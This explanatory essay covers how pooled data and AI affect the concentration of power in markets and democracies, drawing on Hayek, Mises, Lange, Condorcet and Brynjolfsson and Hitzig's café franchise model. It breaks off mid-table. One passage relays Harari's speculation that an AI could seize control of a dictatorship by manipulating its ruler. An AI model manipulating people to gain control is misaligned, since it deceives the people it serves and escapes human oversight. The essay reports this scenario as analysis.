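# How information advantages from pooled data affect the concentration of power in democracies and markets

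## Data, knowledge and the power to decide

Data aggregation means collecting records about many people, firms or events in one place to analyse them together. Shops, banks, search engines, tax offices and police forces all do it, and cheap storage and machine learning let them do it on a scale that no firm or ministry could manage a few decades ago. Economists disagree about how this affects the distribution of power. Some expect the largest data holders to increase their lead over rivals and to gain power over customers and citizens as well. Others think that much of the knowledge needed to run a business or a country never reaches a database. The argument goes back to the 1920s, when Ludwig von Mises and other economists began to dispute whether a planning board could run a whole economy without market prices.

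### Who should decide what to bake?

A chain of forty cafés might send every sale from every till to a computer at head office. Each café's manager, meanwhile, knows her own street. One might know that the school opposite is holding its summer fair on Thursday and that the bakery on the corner is about to close for good. Someone has to decide how many almond croissants to bake for Thursday morning. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses a café franchise to examine the same problem. The example works well because neither the manager nor head office has an obviously better claim to the decision.

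Data are the raw records: 8.14 on Tuesday, one almond croissant, £2.80. They become information when they bear on a decision. Suppose an analyst at head office lines up a year of sales with the weather and finds that croissant sales double on wet mornings. No manager could be sure of that from one shop. Head office staff now have an information advantage over her: they know something relevant to a decision or a bargain that she does not. But she has one over them too, because nobody could learn about the fair from the tills. (Nor could anyone learn from the tills how many people walked out because the croissants had run out.)

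The fair is an example of dispersed knowledge, meaning facts about particular times, places and preferences that are scattered among many people. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave the classic account of it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, with examples such as a machine that stands partly idle or a steamer about to sail half empty. Sometimes the manager can simply ring head office. But Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, point out that it is easy to see only afterwards that a particular fact mattered and would have been easy to pass on. To pass it on in time, the manager has to know beforehand that it will matter, or else send everything she knows about the street, most of it useless. Jensen and Meckling call knowledge "specific" when it is costly to transfer and "general" when it is cheap to transfer, as prices and quantities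 are. A transfer also requires the recipient to understand the knowledge well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book does not count as a transfer of physics.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, such as a baker's feel for when dough needs four more minutes. It differs from dispersed knowledge, though people often treat the two as the same. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems in organisational work, has a useful rule for telling them apart. Knowledge is dispersed if you have to ask another person for it, as with news of a school fair. It is tacit only if that person could not readily explain it, so that you would have to learn it from examples or practice.

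Codification turns what people know into records, rules or model weights (the numbers inside a trained AI system) that others can store, copy and move. A bakery chain could write a baker's habits on a recipe card, or film her for a month and train a model on the footage. The second method is more plausible than it may sound: *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites work by Cho and colleagues in which language models extracted useful tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour. Codification matters for power because the firm can then own know-how that only the baker used to have.

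For Jensen and Meckling, a decision right is the right to decide on an action and take it, and a person has power when such a decision takes effect. When one person has the knowledge and another has the decision right, a firm can pass the knowledge to the decision-maker or give the decision right to the person who knows. Both options have drawbacks. A café manager who decides for herself may bake whatever is easiest. A head office that keeps the decision must spend resources to learn what she knows, and may learn it too late. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), restating Hayek, stresses that a centre has trouble reacting in time as well as collecting knowledge. Some decisions also depend on each other. If the forty cafés share one kitchen and one van, they can't order independently, and someone at the centre has to coordinate their orders.

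Mrs. Fields, an American cookie chain, centralised many of its stores' decisions in the 1980s. Software at head office determined when stores should mix dough, when they should bake, which varieties they should push, and even when they should hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the founder, Debbi Fields, on what remained for the manager: "to execute the plan – not to plan". The Los Angeles Times profile *Mrs. Fields* (1987), which follows her through a working day, suggests that she still relied on staff for information. The computer linked her to more than 500 stores and set their hourly sales goals, but she also took about a hundred phone messages a day from staff. When the printout showed one new store 56% down, she had to ring the person responsible for it to find out why.

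The same terms apply to a government. Its data include tax returns, school registers and photographs of number plates. They become information when an official finds, say, that attendance in one district collapses every autumn. Parents and teachers there know why, which is dispersed knowledge. A midwife's sense that something is wrong in a household is tacit knowledge. Censuses, land registers and scoring rules for welfare claims are examples of codification. Decision rights determine who may close a school, freeze an account or detain a suspect. Each side again has an information advantage, since the official has read the citizen's file, while the citizen knows what she earns in cash and what she thinks of the government.

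The comparison between a café chain and a government is limited, because a manager who dislikes the chain can look for work at another more easily than most citizens can move to another country. Jensen and Meckling also trace every decision right in a modern society back to the police powers of the state, meaning its threat of physical force. The chain relies on the state for that force when it enforces a lease, while the government can use force itself.

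### Deciding better, taking more, staying in charge

"Knowledge is power" combines at least three claims. The efficiency claim is that whoever holds the data makes better decisions, the bargaining claim is that the data holder can extract more from the people it deals with, and the entrenchment claim is that the data holder becomes hard to remove. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another.

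*The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) uses a small model to show why efficiency and bargaining power should be analysed separately. A wholesaler and a retailer each choose how much effort to put in. Revenue is the square root of the product of their efforts, and an effort of L costs whoever makes it ½L². At first each knows something essential that the other doesn't, so they split the revenue equally. Both put in too little effort, because each bears the full cost of extra effort but keeps only half the revenue it brings in. Then sensors and prediction software give the wholesaler everything the retailer knew about local demand. The wholesaler no longer has to bargain, and pays the retailer enough to cover the cost of the best level of effort.

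| | Each holds essential knowledge | Wholesaler holds it all |
|---|---|---|
| Effort by each | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total revenue | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total surplus after costs | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| Wholesaler's surplus | 3/32 | 1/4 |
| Retailer's surplus | 3/32 | 0 |

The total surplus rises by a third, but the retailer's share of it falls to zero. The retailer still takes in 1/8, as before, but works twice as hard for it. Whether the change looks like an improvement therefore depends on whether one considers the total or the retailer's share. The model does not cover entrenchment, so a better wholesaler could still appear the following year.

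In that example efficiency and bargaining power change together, but either can change without the other. Suppose every café chain in town buys the same weather-based sales forecast. They all become more efficient because they throw away fewer croissants, but competition passes the saving on to customers, and no chain gains on another or becomes any safer from bankruptcy. Now suppose that head office notices, from its staff records, that a manager has just bought a house near her café and has twice refused a transfer, so it offers her a smaller pay rise. The company uses its bargaining power to keep money she would otherwise have received, without running the café any more efficiently. It may lose that power if a rival opens across the road and offers her a job.

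It is harder to find a case where data entrenches those in power without also helping them decide better or take more. Suppose the head office of a bakery chain manages the baking badly, and a contract fixes the fee it can charge franchisees for twenty years. The franchisees want to leave but can't, because their supplier accounts, recipes and customer lists exist only on head office's system, in a form no other firm can use. Political cases are usually less clear-cut, because a ruler who is secure in office can generally take more for himself too. But a secret police that knows who prints opposition leaflets can keep a government in power through years of terrible economic decisions.

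Mrs. Fields took decisions away from several hundred store managers, but this central control did not protect the person at the top from her creditors. The Los Angeles Times report *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993) describes how lenders took 79.1% of the company in return for writing off $46 million of debt. Fields gave up the posts of president and chief executive, and her stake fell from about 18% to 8.4%. These losses don't prove that the software worked badly, since the company had borrowed heavily to expand and most of its stores were in malls that suffered in the recession.

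*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) considers how power could become entrenched by looking at whom the powerful have had to rely on. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and company leaders have needed boards and executives. Ordinary people have had some leverage because states and firms needed their labour. If AI systems did that work loyally, the leverage would weaken. This is a forecast, but it identifies a step needed to argue that better information would lead to permanent rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

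### How to tell whether power is concentrating

Power concentration here means that a few actors make a growing share of important decisions, and that others cannot easily refuse, replace or correct those actors. There is no single measure of this, so researchers use partial ones.

In markets, the most common measure of concentration is the share of sales that goes to the largest firms. The four-firm concentration ratio, for example, adds up the shares of the top four. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that this ratio has risen in American retail from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%; across the private sector, it has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Regulators also use measures of concentration to decide which mergers to scrutinise. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the 2023 US guidelines, which lowered the concentration thresholds for scrutiny, still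 shape the agencies' reviews.

National market shares can mislead, however. *The skeptical view in favor of an antitrust push* (Conversable Economist, 2018) relays an example from the economist Carl Shapiro, in which restaurant chains use information technology better than local restaurants and expand at their expense. National concentration rises, but people eat where they live, and a town that loses two independent restaurants and gains three competing chains has more choice than before. National shares can also understate local concentration, since a firm with a tiny national share may own the only café in a valley.

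The markup, the gap between a price and the cost of making one more unit, is a closer measure of bargaining power. But a high markup doesn't necessarily indicate power, because a chain that has spent heavily on ovens and software must charge well above the cost of flour just to break even. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, conclude that neither concentration nor markup trends show a widespread decline in competition, and that many of the changes probably reflect competition at work. According to a critique in The Sling, a publication on competition policy, their way of assessing the evidence could never have led them to find rising concentration. The dispute is partly about where a market's boundaries lie, which a national retail ratio can't determine.

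Neither market shares nor markups show who makes the decisions. At Walmart, central managers came to choose which items each store would stock and in what quantity. A chain with 5% of the market could take these decisions away from its forty café managers without changing its market share. A town may also be unable to refuse a firm, whatever the firm's market share or markups. Brynjolfsson and Benzell retell the story of Independence, Iowa, whose mayor recalled that if the town had refused Walmart, the company would have built in a nearby town and drawn away the same shoppers. In its first full year in Independence, the store sold $10 million of goods, while the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. A dozen local businesses closed over the next four years.

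In politics, the definition can be used to test whether citizens can withhold their records, whether officials can decline unlawful orders, whether voters can remove the decider, and whether a court, an auditor or a newspaper can expose a mistake and get it reversed. The results may differ from what a measure of size would suggest. According to figures in *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Economic power looks fairly dispersed by that measure, but almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

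Elections can also leave the real decision-maker in place. *Harder Than the Task* uses the term "real authority" for effective control that comes partly from holding the relevant knowledge. If one official understands the database and the minister signs whatever that official recommends, voting out the minister may change very little.

### Four views

Four positions compete over what pooled data do to power:

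- The knowledge that matters most cannot be gathered in one place, so whoever tries to decide everything from the centre will decide badly. This is Hayek's view.
- AI can codify that knowledge and process it, which makes central control efficient in places where it used to fail, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue.
- Knowing more than others gives power over them whether or not it leads to better decisions.
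- Data advantages are small or short-lived, because each additional record helps less than the last and rivals can catch up.

Some of these views can be true together. A government might plan its economy badly and still know enough to intimidate its critics. The views differ on a few questions that evidence can help answer. How much of what the café manager knows can be written down, and can it reach head office in time to be used? Will she report it truthfully if head office might use it against her? How many records does a rival need before its forecasts are nearly as good? When central knowledge makes the enterprise more productive, who keeps the gain? Can the people who lose out still refuse, vote or work for somebody else?

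## The case that useful knowledge cannot be gathered in one place

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, opened the dispute with a narrower complaint than the one people now associate with Hayek. He asked how a state that owned every mine, factory and railway would choose between different ways of making things. He granted that its officials might know exactly which goods people wanted most, and that citizens could swap their rations, which would give consumer goods prices of a sort. For example, if smokers trade five cigarettes for a cigar, an office that hands out three cigarettes in place of a cigar shortchanges the people who get the cigarettes. But nobody in such a state would buy or sell blast furnaces, so they would have no price.

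Mises's main example was a new railway line, which would make some journeys cheaper but use up iron, coal, machinery and labour to build. Socialist planners can list all of these, but they have no common unit for comparing them. A private company converts them into money, at prices that reflect what other firms would pay for the same iron. Mises thought that the planners would still reach a decision, but that they would have to base it on "vague estimates".

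Many socialists wanted to use hours of labour as the common unit. Mises replied with an example of two goods that each take ten hours to make. The first needs eight hours of direct work plus two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. The second needs nine hours of direct work and one unit of the material. The two goods are equal in labour hours, even though the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

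Mises allowed two exceptions, neither of which resembles an industrial country. A farmer living alone can compare hunting with grazing by looking at the results, and an economy in which nothing changed could keep repeating what had worked before. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), which sides with Mises, reduces his argument to three steps. Without private ownership of the means of production, there is no market for them; without a market, there are no prices that reflect scarcity; and without those prices, rational calculation is impossible. Socialist economists disputed the claim that only a market can produce such prices.

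### A board that corrects its guesses

Economists already knew that the prices in a balanced economy solve a set of equations. In an essay reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), Hayek quotes Vilfredo Pareto, who counted 70,699 equations for a society of 100 people and 700 goods. The equations determine 70,000 quantities, one for each combination of person and good, and 699 prices measured against the remaining good. Pareto concluded that the only practical way to solve them was to watch what the market did.

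Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, answered that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for every material and machine, and factory managers must take it as given. The board then raises the price of any good that runs short and lowers it if stocks pile up.

Suppose that at £100 a tonne factories order 100,000 tonnes of steel and mills offer 60,000, and that each extra £1 cuts orders by 1,000 tonnes and raises output by the same amount. The board raises the price by 25p for every thousand tonnes of shortage and cuts it at the same rate for a surplus. The price goes to £110, which halves the shortage to 20,000 tonnes, then to £115, and keeps approaching £120, where orders and output are both 80,000 tonnes. Nobody on the board needs to know what the steel is for. But if the board changes the price by £1.25 per thousand tonnes,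 the price jumps to £150, drops to £75 and then rises to £187.50, moving further from £120 each time. Lange later acknowledged that he had assumed prices would settle.

Lerner (1936), in *A Note on Socialist Economics*, liked the scheme but thought Lange had the wrong rule for output. Lange wanted each good's price to equal its lowest average cost, as under perfect competition. Lerner argued that price should equal marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. If a railway's trains are half empty, carrying one more passenger costs it almost nothing. A fare high enough to pay for the track would keep some passengers away, which is wasteful even if the railway would run at a loss with a lower fare. In the 1938 version of Lange's scheme, which Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) summarise in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, managers follow the marginal-cost rule too.

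Lerner's correction makes economic sense, but it makes managers harder to judge, because a loss is no longer a sign of failure. Hayek had already asked in 1935 how the state would tell a good manager from a bad one. An invention can make a well-run plant obsolete, and a manager who never makes a loss may never take a risk. Officials would also have to decide whether to hand over a machine to someone who promises to get more out of it. Hayek expected them to prefer safe projects. The economist David Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, adds that managers have little reason to follow the board's rules. A firm must give its profit to the board, so it may prefer to spend the money on its own workers and report higher costs.

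Another problem is that factories order more steel than exists while the board is still raising the price to £120. A market gives the steel to whoever pays most. Cottrell and Cockshott, who defend central planning, think that Lange left it unclear who would get the steel under his board, and that missed deliveries could spread from plant to plant.

### Why the users of tin need not know about the mine

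By 1945 Hayek had largely stopped arguing about how hard the equations were to solve and instead argued that nobody could obtain the numbers to put into them.

Hayek's example of how a market copes is a shortage of tin. Suppose a flood closes a large mine. Smelters who relied on it bid for ore elsewhere, and the price of tin goes up. A cannery manager on another continent learns only that tin has become more expensive. She tries a thinner coating on her cans and puts some of her fruit in glass jars. The glassworks then needs more sand and fuel, so their prices rise slightly too, and people who have never bought tin adjust in turn. It makes no difference to the cannery whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a profitable new use for tin. Hayek thought it "very significant" that the cause doesn't matter, because it means each user can act correctly on very little knowledge. The higher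 price also gives the manager a reason to act, which a ministry's notice would not.

Prices do this imperfectly. Hayek conceded that they work less well when they are rigid. They also leave out whatever nobody pays for, as Mises acknowledged with the example of a waterworks that spoils a beautiful waterfall. Cottrell and Cockshott point out that a firm can cut its costs by running down a natural resource that is cheap today. So the tin example shows that a market can spread news of a shortage very economically, but not that market prices are right.

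The case against planners combines several claims, and some could be false while others are true. Hardly anyone denies that knowledge is dispersed, but Hayek also held that much of it could not reach a central authority as statistics. Compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. This was a good objection to a ministry in 1945, but it is weaker against a database that keeps every till receipt as a separate record, with its time and place.

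Another claim is that much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot easily put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case for tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) and earlier work. Readers often credit the claim to Hayek, but most of his 1945 examples are facts people could easily state, such as that a ship is half empty. The claim fails wherever a recording of an expert at work is enough to reproduce the skill.

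Knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and that goods keep flowing because someone steps in at once when a supplier fails to deliver. National totals can stay steady while thousands of people make these adjustments, so the adjustments don't show up in them. To succeed, a central planner would have to receive news and send back orders before the situation changed again.

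Finally, some knowledge exists only because people trade and compete. Nobody knows how many customers will pay £3.50 for a pistachio croissant until a café sells them at that price, or how cheaply a baker could make one until a rival tries to undercut the café. Hayek developed this point in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. A survey is a poor substitute because people answer it without spending any money. This claim is the hardest to overcome with better records, because there is nothing to record until people trade.

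### What a faster computer solves

Lange received Hayek's 1940 criticism of his scheme and promised to reply that autumn. *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (Kowalik, 1987) reports that Lange replied only a quarter of a century later. Kowalik attributes the delay to Lange's shift towards favouring a mixed economy with a real market, which needed no separate theory of socialism.

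Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). Hayek had said that planners could not solve the equations, and Lange now asked, "so what's the trouble?", since a computer would solve them in less than a second. He described the market as "a computing device of the preelectronic age", and a poor one, because it is slow, it fluctuates, and each price change before it reaches a solution makes some people richer and others poorer. He still saw a use for the market in solving problems too large for any computer and in distributing consumer goods, which shops already did well enough. Actual sales would also have to confirm the computer's forecasts.

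Lange thought a market was inadequate for long-term investment in any case. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, and a large investment changes those conditions. For example, nobody wanted a television set before there was a television industry. He proposed that planners use shadow prices. A shadow price is how much the planner's target, such as national income, would rise with one more unit of something scarce. If another tonne of iron would add £90 and another hour of labour £3, the planner can compare iron with labour even though nobody has sold either.

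This largely answers Mises, who had said that planners would have no common unit. But it works only if the planner already knows what each plant can produce and how much people want each product. Lange's essay takes these numbers as given and deals only with the calculation, while Hayek denied that anyone could know them.

Faster computers help a little with knowledge that goes out of date, because a plan calculated in a second uses more recent information than one that takes a year. They don't shorten the wait for the café manager to mention the school fair. Sensors and networks do more to reduce that delay, while codifying tacit skill requires recordings and methods of learning from them. None of these can supply the results of a trial that nobody has run. The economist Don Lavoie, whose 1985 book *Rivalry and Central Planning* revived the Austrian side of the debate, argued that planners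 could not even write down the equations. He criticised Hayek for mentioning how many there were, because this suggested that better computers might overcome the problem.

Cottrell and Cockshott disagree with Lavoie. They accept that an economy has to experiment but not that only private entrepreneurs can do it, and they propose that a socialist state set aside part of its labour for trying new products and methods. Two or more agencies would hold the money, so that an inventor rejected by one could try another. Public bodies do fund successful inventions, so Hayek's followers can't dismiss the proposal. But the second agency is there because the first may be wrong, which is a large part of the reason for having competitors. An official would still have to decide when to stop funding a failure, which was Hayek's question in 1935.

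In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI could replace markets, because he agrees with Hayek that an economy has to create information and adapt to change as well as process existing data. He also quotes Hayek's remark that the relevant knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" and infers that even an all-powerful language model could not handle it. This inference is weaker than the argument about creating information, because Hayek's stated reason was that statistics lump different things together, and a language model can read a manager's message about the school fair without putting it in any category.

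Acemoglu also argues that even a central authority with excellent information might use it badly, as he says Stalin did in extracting grain from Ukraine during the famine of the early 1930s. He adds that private firms can centralise information too. In 2023 he saw Alphabet and Microsoft leading the development of generative AI, and he could imagine much of humanity getting its information from a single model. He concludes that keeping knowledge and decisions decentralised may now require more regulation, although people have long used Hayek to argue against it.

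### What voters know between them

Governments also have to decide matters that have no price, such as whether to fight a war or close a hospital. Citizens hold scattered knowledge about these as well, and a vote is one way to use it. The mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this should succeed. Suppose there are two options, one of them is correct, and each voter has the same chance *p* of choosing it, independently of the others. For an odd number *n* of voters, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

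C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*.

If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9%. Among 101 voters, about 56 will be right on average, give or take 5, so the number can easily fall below the 51 needed for a majority. Among 1,001, about 551 will be right, give or take 16, so the number will very rarely fall below 501. The theorem also implies that larger electorates do worse if each voter is right less than half the time. At 45%, a majority of 101 is right only 16% of the time.

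Voters' independence matters as much as their competence. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of being right on four questions out of five, but only a 35% chance on the fifth because everyone has heard the same false story. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall.

| Number of voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
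| 11 | 63% | 63% |
| 101 | 84% | 78% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

A million voters would still be right only 80% of the time, because on the fifth question a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong. The correlation between any two votes in this example is only 0.04, which a pollster could easily overlook. If everyone copied one newspaper that was right 55% of the time, the electorate would be right no more often than a single reader. Acemoglu's single AI model could have the same effect.

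In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan compared the American public's answers to economic questions with those of professional economists. He found that the public leaned consistently in certain directions, for example by underrating the benefits of foreign trade, whereas random mistakes would have cancelled out. His test assumes that the economists were right. Voters also have less reason than shoppers to find out the facts, since one vote hardly ever changes the result.

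Counting votes is only one way to use what citizens know. The classicist Josiah Ober, in *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008), argues that ancient Athens did better than rival cities partly because its institutions brought together people with different knowledge. Its Council of 500 drew fifty members by lot from each of ten tribes, and each tribe combined villages from the coast, the interior and the city. A farmer might spend his year on the council beside a shipbuilder and learn whom to ask about timber. This is closer to Hayek's concern than Condorcet's theorem is, because it helps people find the one person who knows something.

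Athens is hard to interpret, though, because it had silver mines and, for a time, an empire, and it excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners from politics. Its assembly also voted in 415 BC to invade Sicily, which ended in disaster. Thucydides wrote that most Athenians did not know how large the island was, and that opponents of the plan kept quiet for fear of looking unpatriotic. Under those conditions, a large majority is no more reliable than a small one.

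In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues more generally that including more people in a decision tends to bring in more ways of thinking about it, and that this can matter more than each person's ability. Where an assembly has to be small, she favours choosing its members by lot. Her argument draws on a result in Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004).

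Hong and Page simulated problem solvers looking for the highest number on a ring of random numbers. Each solver had three jump lengths, say 2, 5 and 11 places, and moved whenever a jump led to a higher number. When one got stuck, the next took over from that point. Groups of solvers picked at random ended up slightly higher than groups of the best individuals, because the best had similar jumps and tended to get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a similar theorem, which assumes that wherever one solver is stuck, some other solver in the pool can improve on the answer. As the pool grows, the top group comes to consist of near copies of the best solver, while a large enough random group will include someone who can make progress wherever another member gets stuck.

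The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The simulation's results also depend on its set-up. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim and colleagues tried smoother landscapes, where neighbouring points have similar values and skill on one problem carries over to another, and found that a group of the best individuals could then outperform a diverse group. The result is also hard to apply to real politics, because Hong and Page's solvers all agree on which number is higher, whereas voters often disagree about what would count as an improvement. It does show that a panel of similar experts can share a blind spot, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a whole electorate will outperform them.

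### Findings that would count against this view

If head offices consistently made better decisions than local managers about unplanned events, such as a flood or a rival's closure, the dispersal of knowledge would matter less than Hayek thought. Good results on ordinary days would be weaker evidence, because routine is easiest to record. If a system trained on an expert's past work matched the expert on unfamiliar cases, that would undermine the claim about tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig believe that AI is already extracting much of this knowledge. Researchers could test how fast knowledge goes out of date by withholding the latest month of data from a planner and measuring how much worse the plan becomes.

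To refute the claim that competition creates knowledge, a central body would have to find new products and cheaper methods about as often as rival firms do, and drop its failures as quickly. The political equivalent would be a small group of experts who regularly did better than large, varied groups of citizens on questions whose answers later became clear. Evidence that most voters' errors come from a few common sources would weaken the argument from Condorcet, but it would not show that any ruler knows better.

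The success of large companies is harder to interpret. Mises observed that state-owned enterprises in a market economy can keep meaningful accounts because the private firms around them still set prices, and the same is true of a company run from head office. Mrs. Fields's software could plan the baking in hundreds of stores, but the chain still bought butter, rented shops and hired staff at market prices.

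## The case that AI makes central control efficient

By the end of the twentieth century, market democracies had grown much richer than centrally planned economies, as Hayek would have expected. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argues that this advantage might not last. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy divides the work among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship tries to do it all in one place. Harari argues that the Soviet economy fell behind partly because nobody in Moscow could process so much information fast enough.

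Machine learning might reverse this, because it generally works better with more data. Harari expects a database holding everything about a billion people to produce much better algorithms than one with partial information on a million. He thinks a government that forced all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical records would gain an immense lead in medical research. Concentrating information, which held dictatorships back in the last century, could then become their main strength.

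Harari's explanation of the Soviet problem is closer to Lange's than to Hayek's, because it blames slow processing rather than missing facts. The DNA example avoids Hayek's objections, since a genome hardly changes and a laboratory anywhere can read it. But the example supports pooling data, which a country can do without a dictator. Denmark, for example, has kept national health registers of its whole population for decades.

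Harari also argues that AI systems could coordinate better than people, an advantage that doesn't depend on the amount of data. Two human drivers may misread each other at a junction, but two self-driving cars could act as parts of a single algorithm. The World Health Organization can't teach every doctor about a new disease overnight, whereas an update could reach billions of AI doctors at once, although a mistake could spread just as quickly. Harari concludes that in some kinds of work it might make sense to replace all the humans, even if some of them are better than the machines, because the gain from coordination would outweigh the loss of individual skill.

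By 2024, when he published *Nexus*, a history of information networks, Harari was less sure that dictators would benefit. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, he calls the idea that AI favours dictatorship "one prominent hypothesis". A centre that relies on AI will still make mistakes, and a dictatorship lacks the courts, free press and real elections that might correct them. AI may also threaten the dictator. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. To take over a dictatorship, an AI would only have to manipulate one person, who is probably paranoid already. By contrast, Harari says in SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an AI that had learned to manipulate the US president could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court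 and state governors.

In 2018 Harari feared AI because he expected it to obey its masters, so the later argument rests on a different view of the technology. That argument also concerns who stays in charge, not how well the centre makes decisions. If an AI did gain control of a dictator, power would be just as concentrated as before.

### Two managers and a headquarters

In their paper with the café franchise example, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig work out how large the gains from coordination must be to outweigh what local people contribute, which Harari doesn't do. They build on the property rights theory of the firm, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed to explain who should own a building or a machine when contracts can't cover everything that matters.

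The model has a headquarters and two managers, each running one café. They first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A court could hardly enforce a clause requiring such effort. Finally, they earn revenue and bargain over it. Each expects to keep only part of what extra effort brings in, so all three do less than would be best for the group. A good ownership arrangement gives them stronger reasons to make an effort.

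The model divides the revenue using the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds to the group over every possible order of joining. The three parties can join in six orders. In three of them, a given manager joins before headquarters and can only run a café alone, because managers can't team up without headquarters in the model. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining two, she joins last.

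Two numbers then determine the result. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters can direct both cafés instead of only one. For example, if the cafés share a van, a manager who learns when her customers want rye bread also helps headquarters decide where to send the other café's surplus. The autonomy parameter, α, is the value of her extra effort when she runs her café alone, as a share of its value when she runs that café with headquarters. It is zero if her extra effort is worthless without headquarters and one if it is worth just as much.

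Suppose a little more effort by the manager would bring in £6 if she and headquarters ran only her café, and α is 0.2, so the same effort would bring in £1.20 if she ran it alone. If she owns the café, she expects a sixth of the £6 and half of the £1.20, for a total of £1.60. If headquarters owns both cafés and knows how to run them, she has nothing to run alone, and she expects a sixth of £6 × λ instead of a sixth of £6. Under either arrangement, she also gets a third of whatever her effort adds when all three work together, so the table omits that share.

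| | Manager owns her café | Headquarters owns both |
|---|---|---|
| Only the manager can hold local knowledge | £1.60 | £1.00 |
| Headquarters can acquire it, λ = 1.5 | £1.60 | £1.50 |
| Headquarters can acquire it, λ = 2 | £1.60 | £2.00 |

The top row is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument. They assume a café is useless without knowledge of its street, and that this knowledge is inalienable, meaning the manager can't transfer it. When a headquarters that owns both cafés bargains with one manager, it can't use the other café, so there is nothing to coordinate and λ doesn't affect the bargain. Central ownership also takes away the income the manager could have earned alone. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, so local ownership produces more however large λ is.

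Codification reverses this because the knowledge can now go to headquarters along with the café. Besides learning know-how from people at work, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note, AI can read old paper records and find patterns that nobody knew about, such as signs of card fraud. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge, central ownership yields more in total if

λ > 1 + 3α,

which is 1.6 when α is 0.2. If α is zero, any gain from coordination is enough.

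This condition is sufficient but not necessary. When headquarters can acquire the knowledge, owning the cafés always gives it a stronger incentive to invest, for example in better forecasting. Above the threshold, the managers have stronger incentives too, so the total must rise. Below it, as in the middle row, headquarters tries harder but the managers try less hard, so the total could rise or fall. Central ownership might still raise it if headquarters' work matters much more than the managers'.

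The model covers only part of what worried Hayek, and leaves out his main fear, that people would make bad decisions for lack of facts. Its three parties end up working together with all the knowledge that any of them has, whoever owns the cafés, and ownership affects only how hard they prepare. So codification may remove one reason for local ownership, but it doesn't follow that a headquarters with the codified knowledge would choose well.

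The £2.00 in the bottom row also depends on headquarters still needing the manager. She owns nothing but works harder than an owner would because she expects to bargain for part of a larger gain. If AI had copied everything useful about her, she would have as little to bargain with as the retailer in Brynjolfsson and Benzell's example.

### When headquarters has a hundred cafés to run

Forty managers who all deal with one another directly have 780 links to maintain, but only forty if everything goes through headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make this general point in favour of a hub, and add that headquarters can discipline a manager by cutting her off from the whole network. But someone at the hub has to make sense of all the messages, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second.

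Their larger model therefore has *N* managers and a headquarters that can process only *K* of the cafés. If the managers are all alike, central ownership yields more when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With two managers and a headquarters that can process both cafés, this gives 1 + 3α again. With 100 managers and α at 0.2, the threshold falls as follows:

| Cafés headquarters can process | λ must exceed |
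|---|---|
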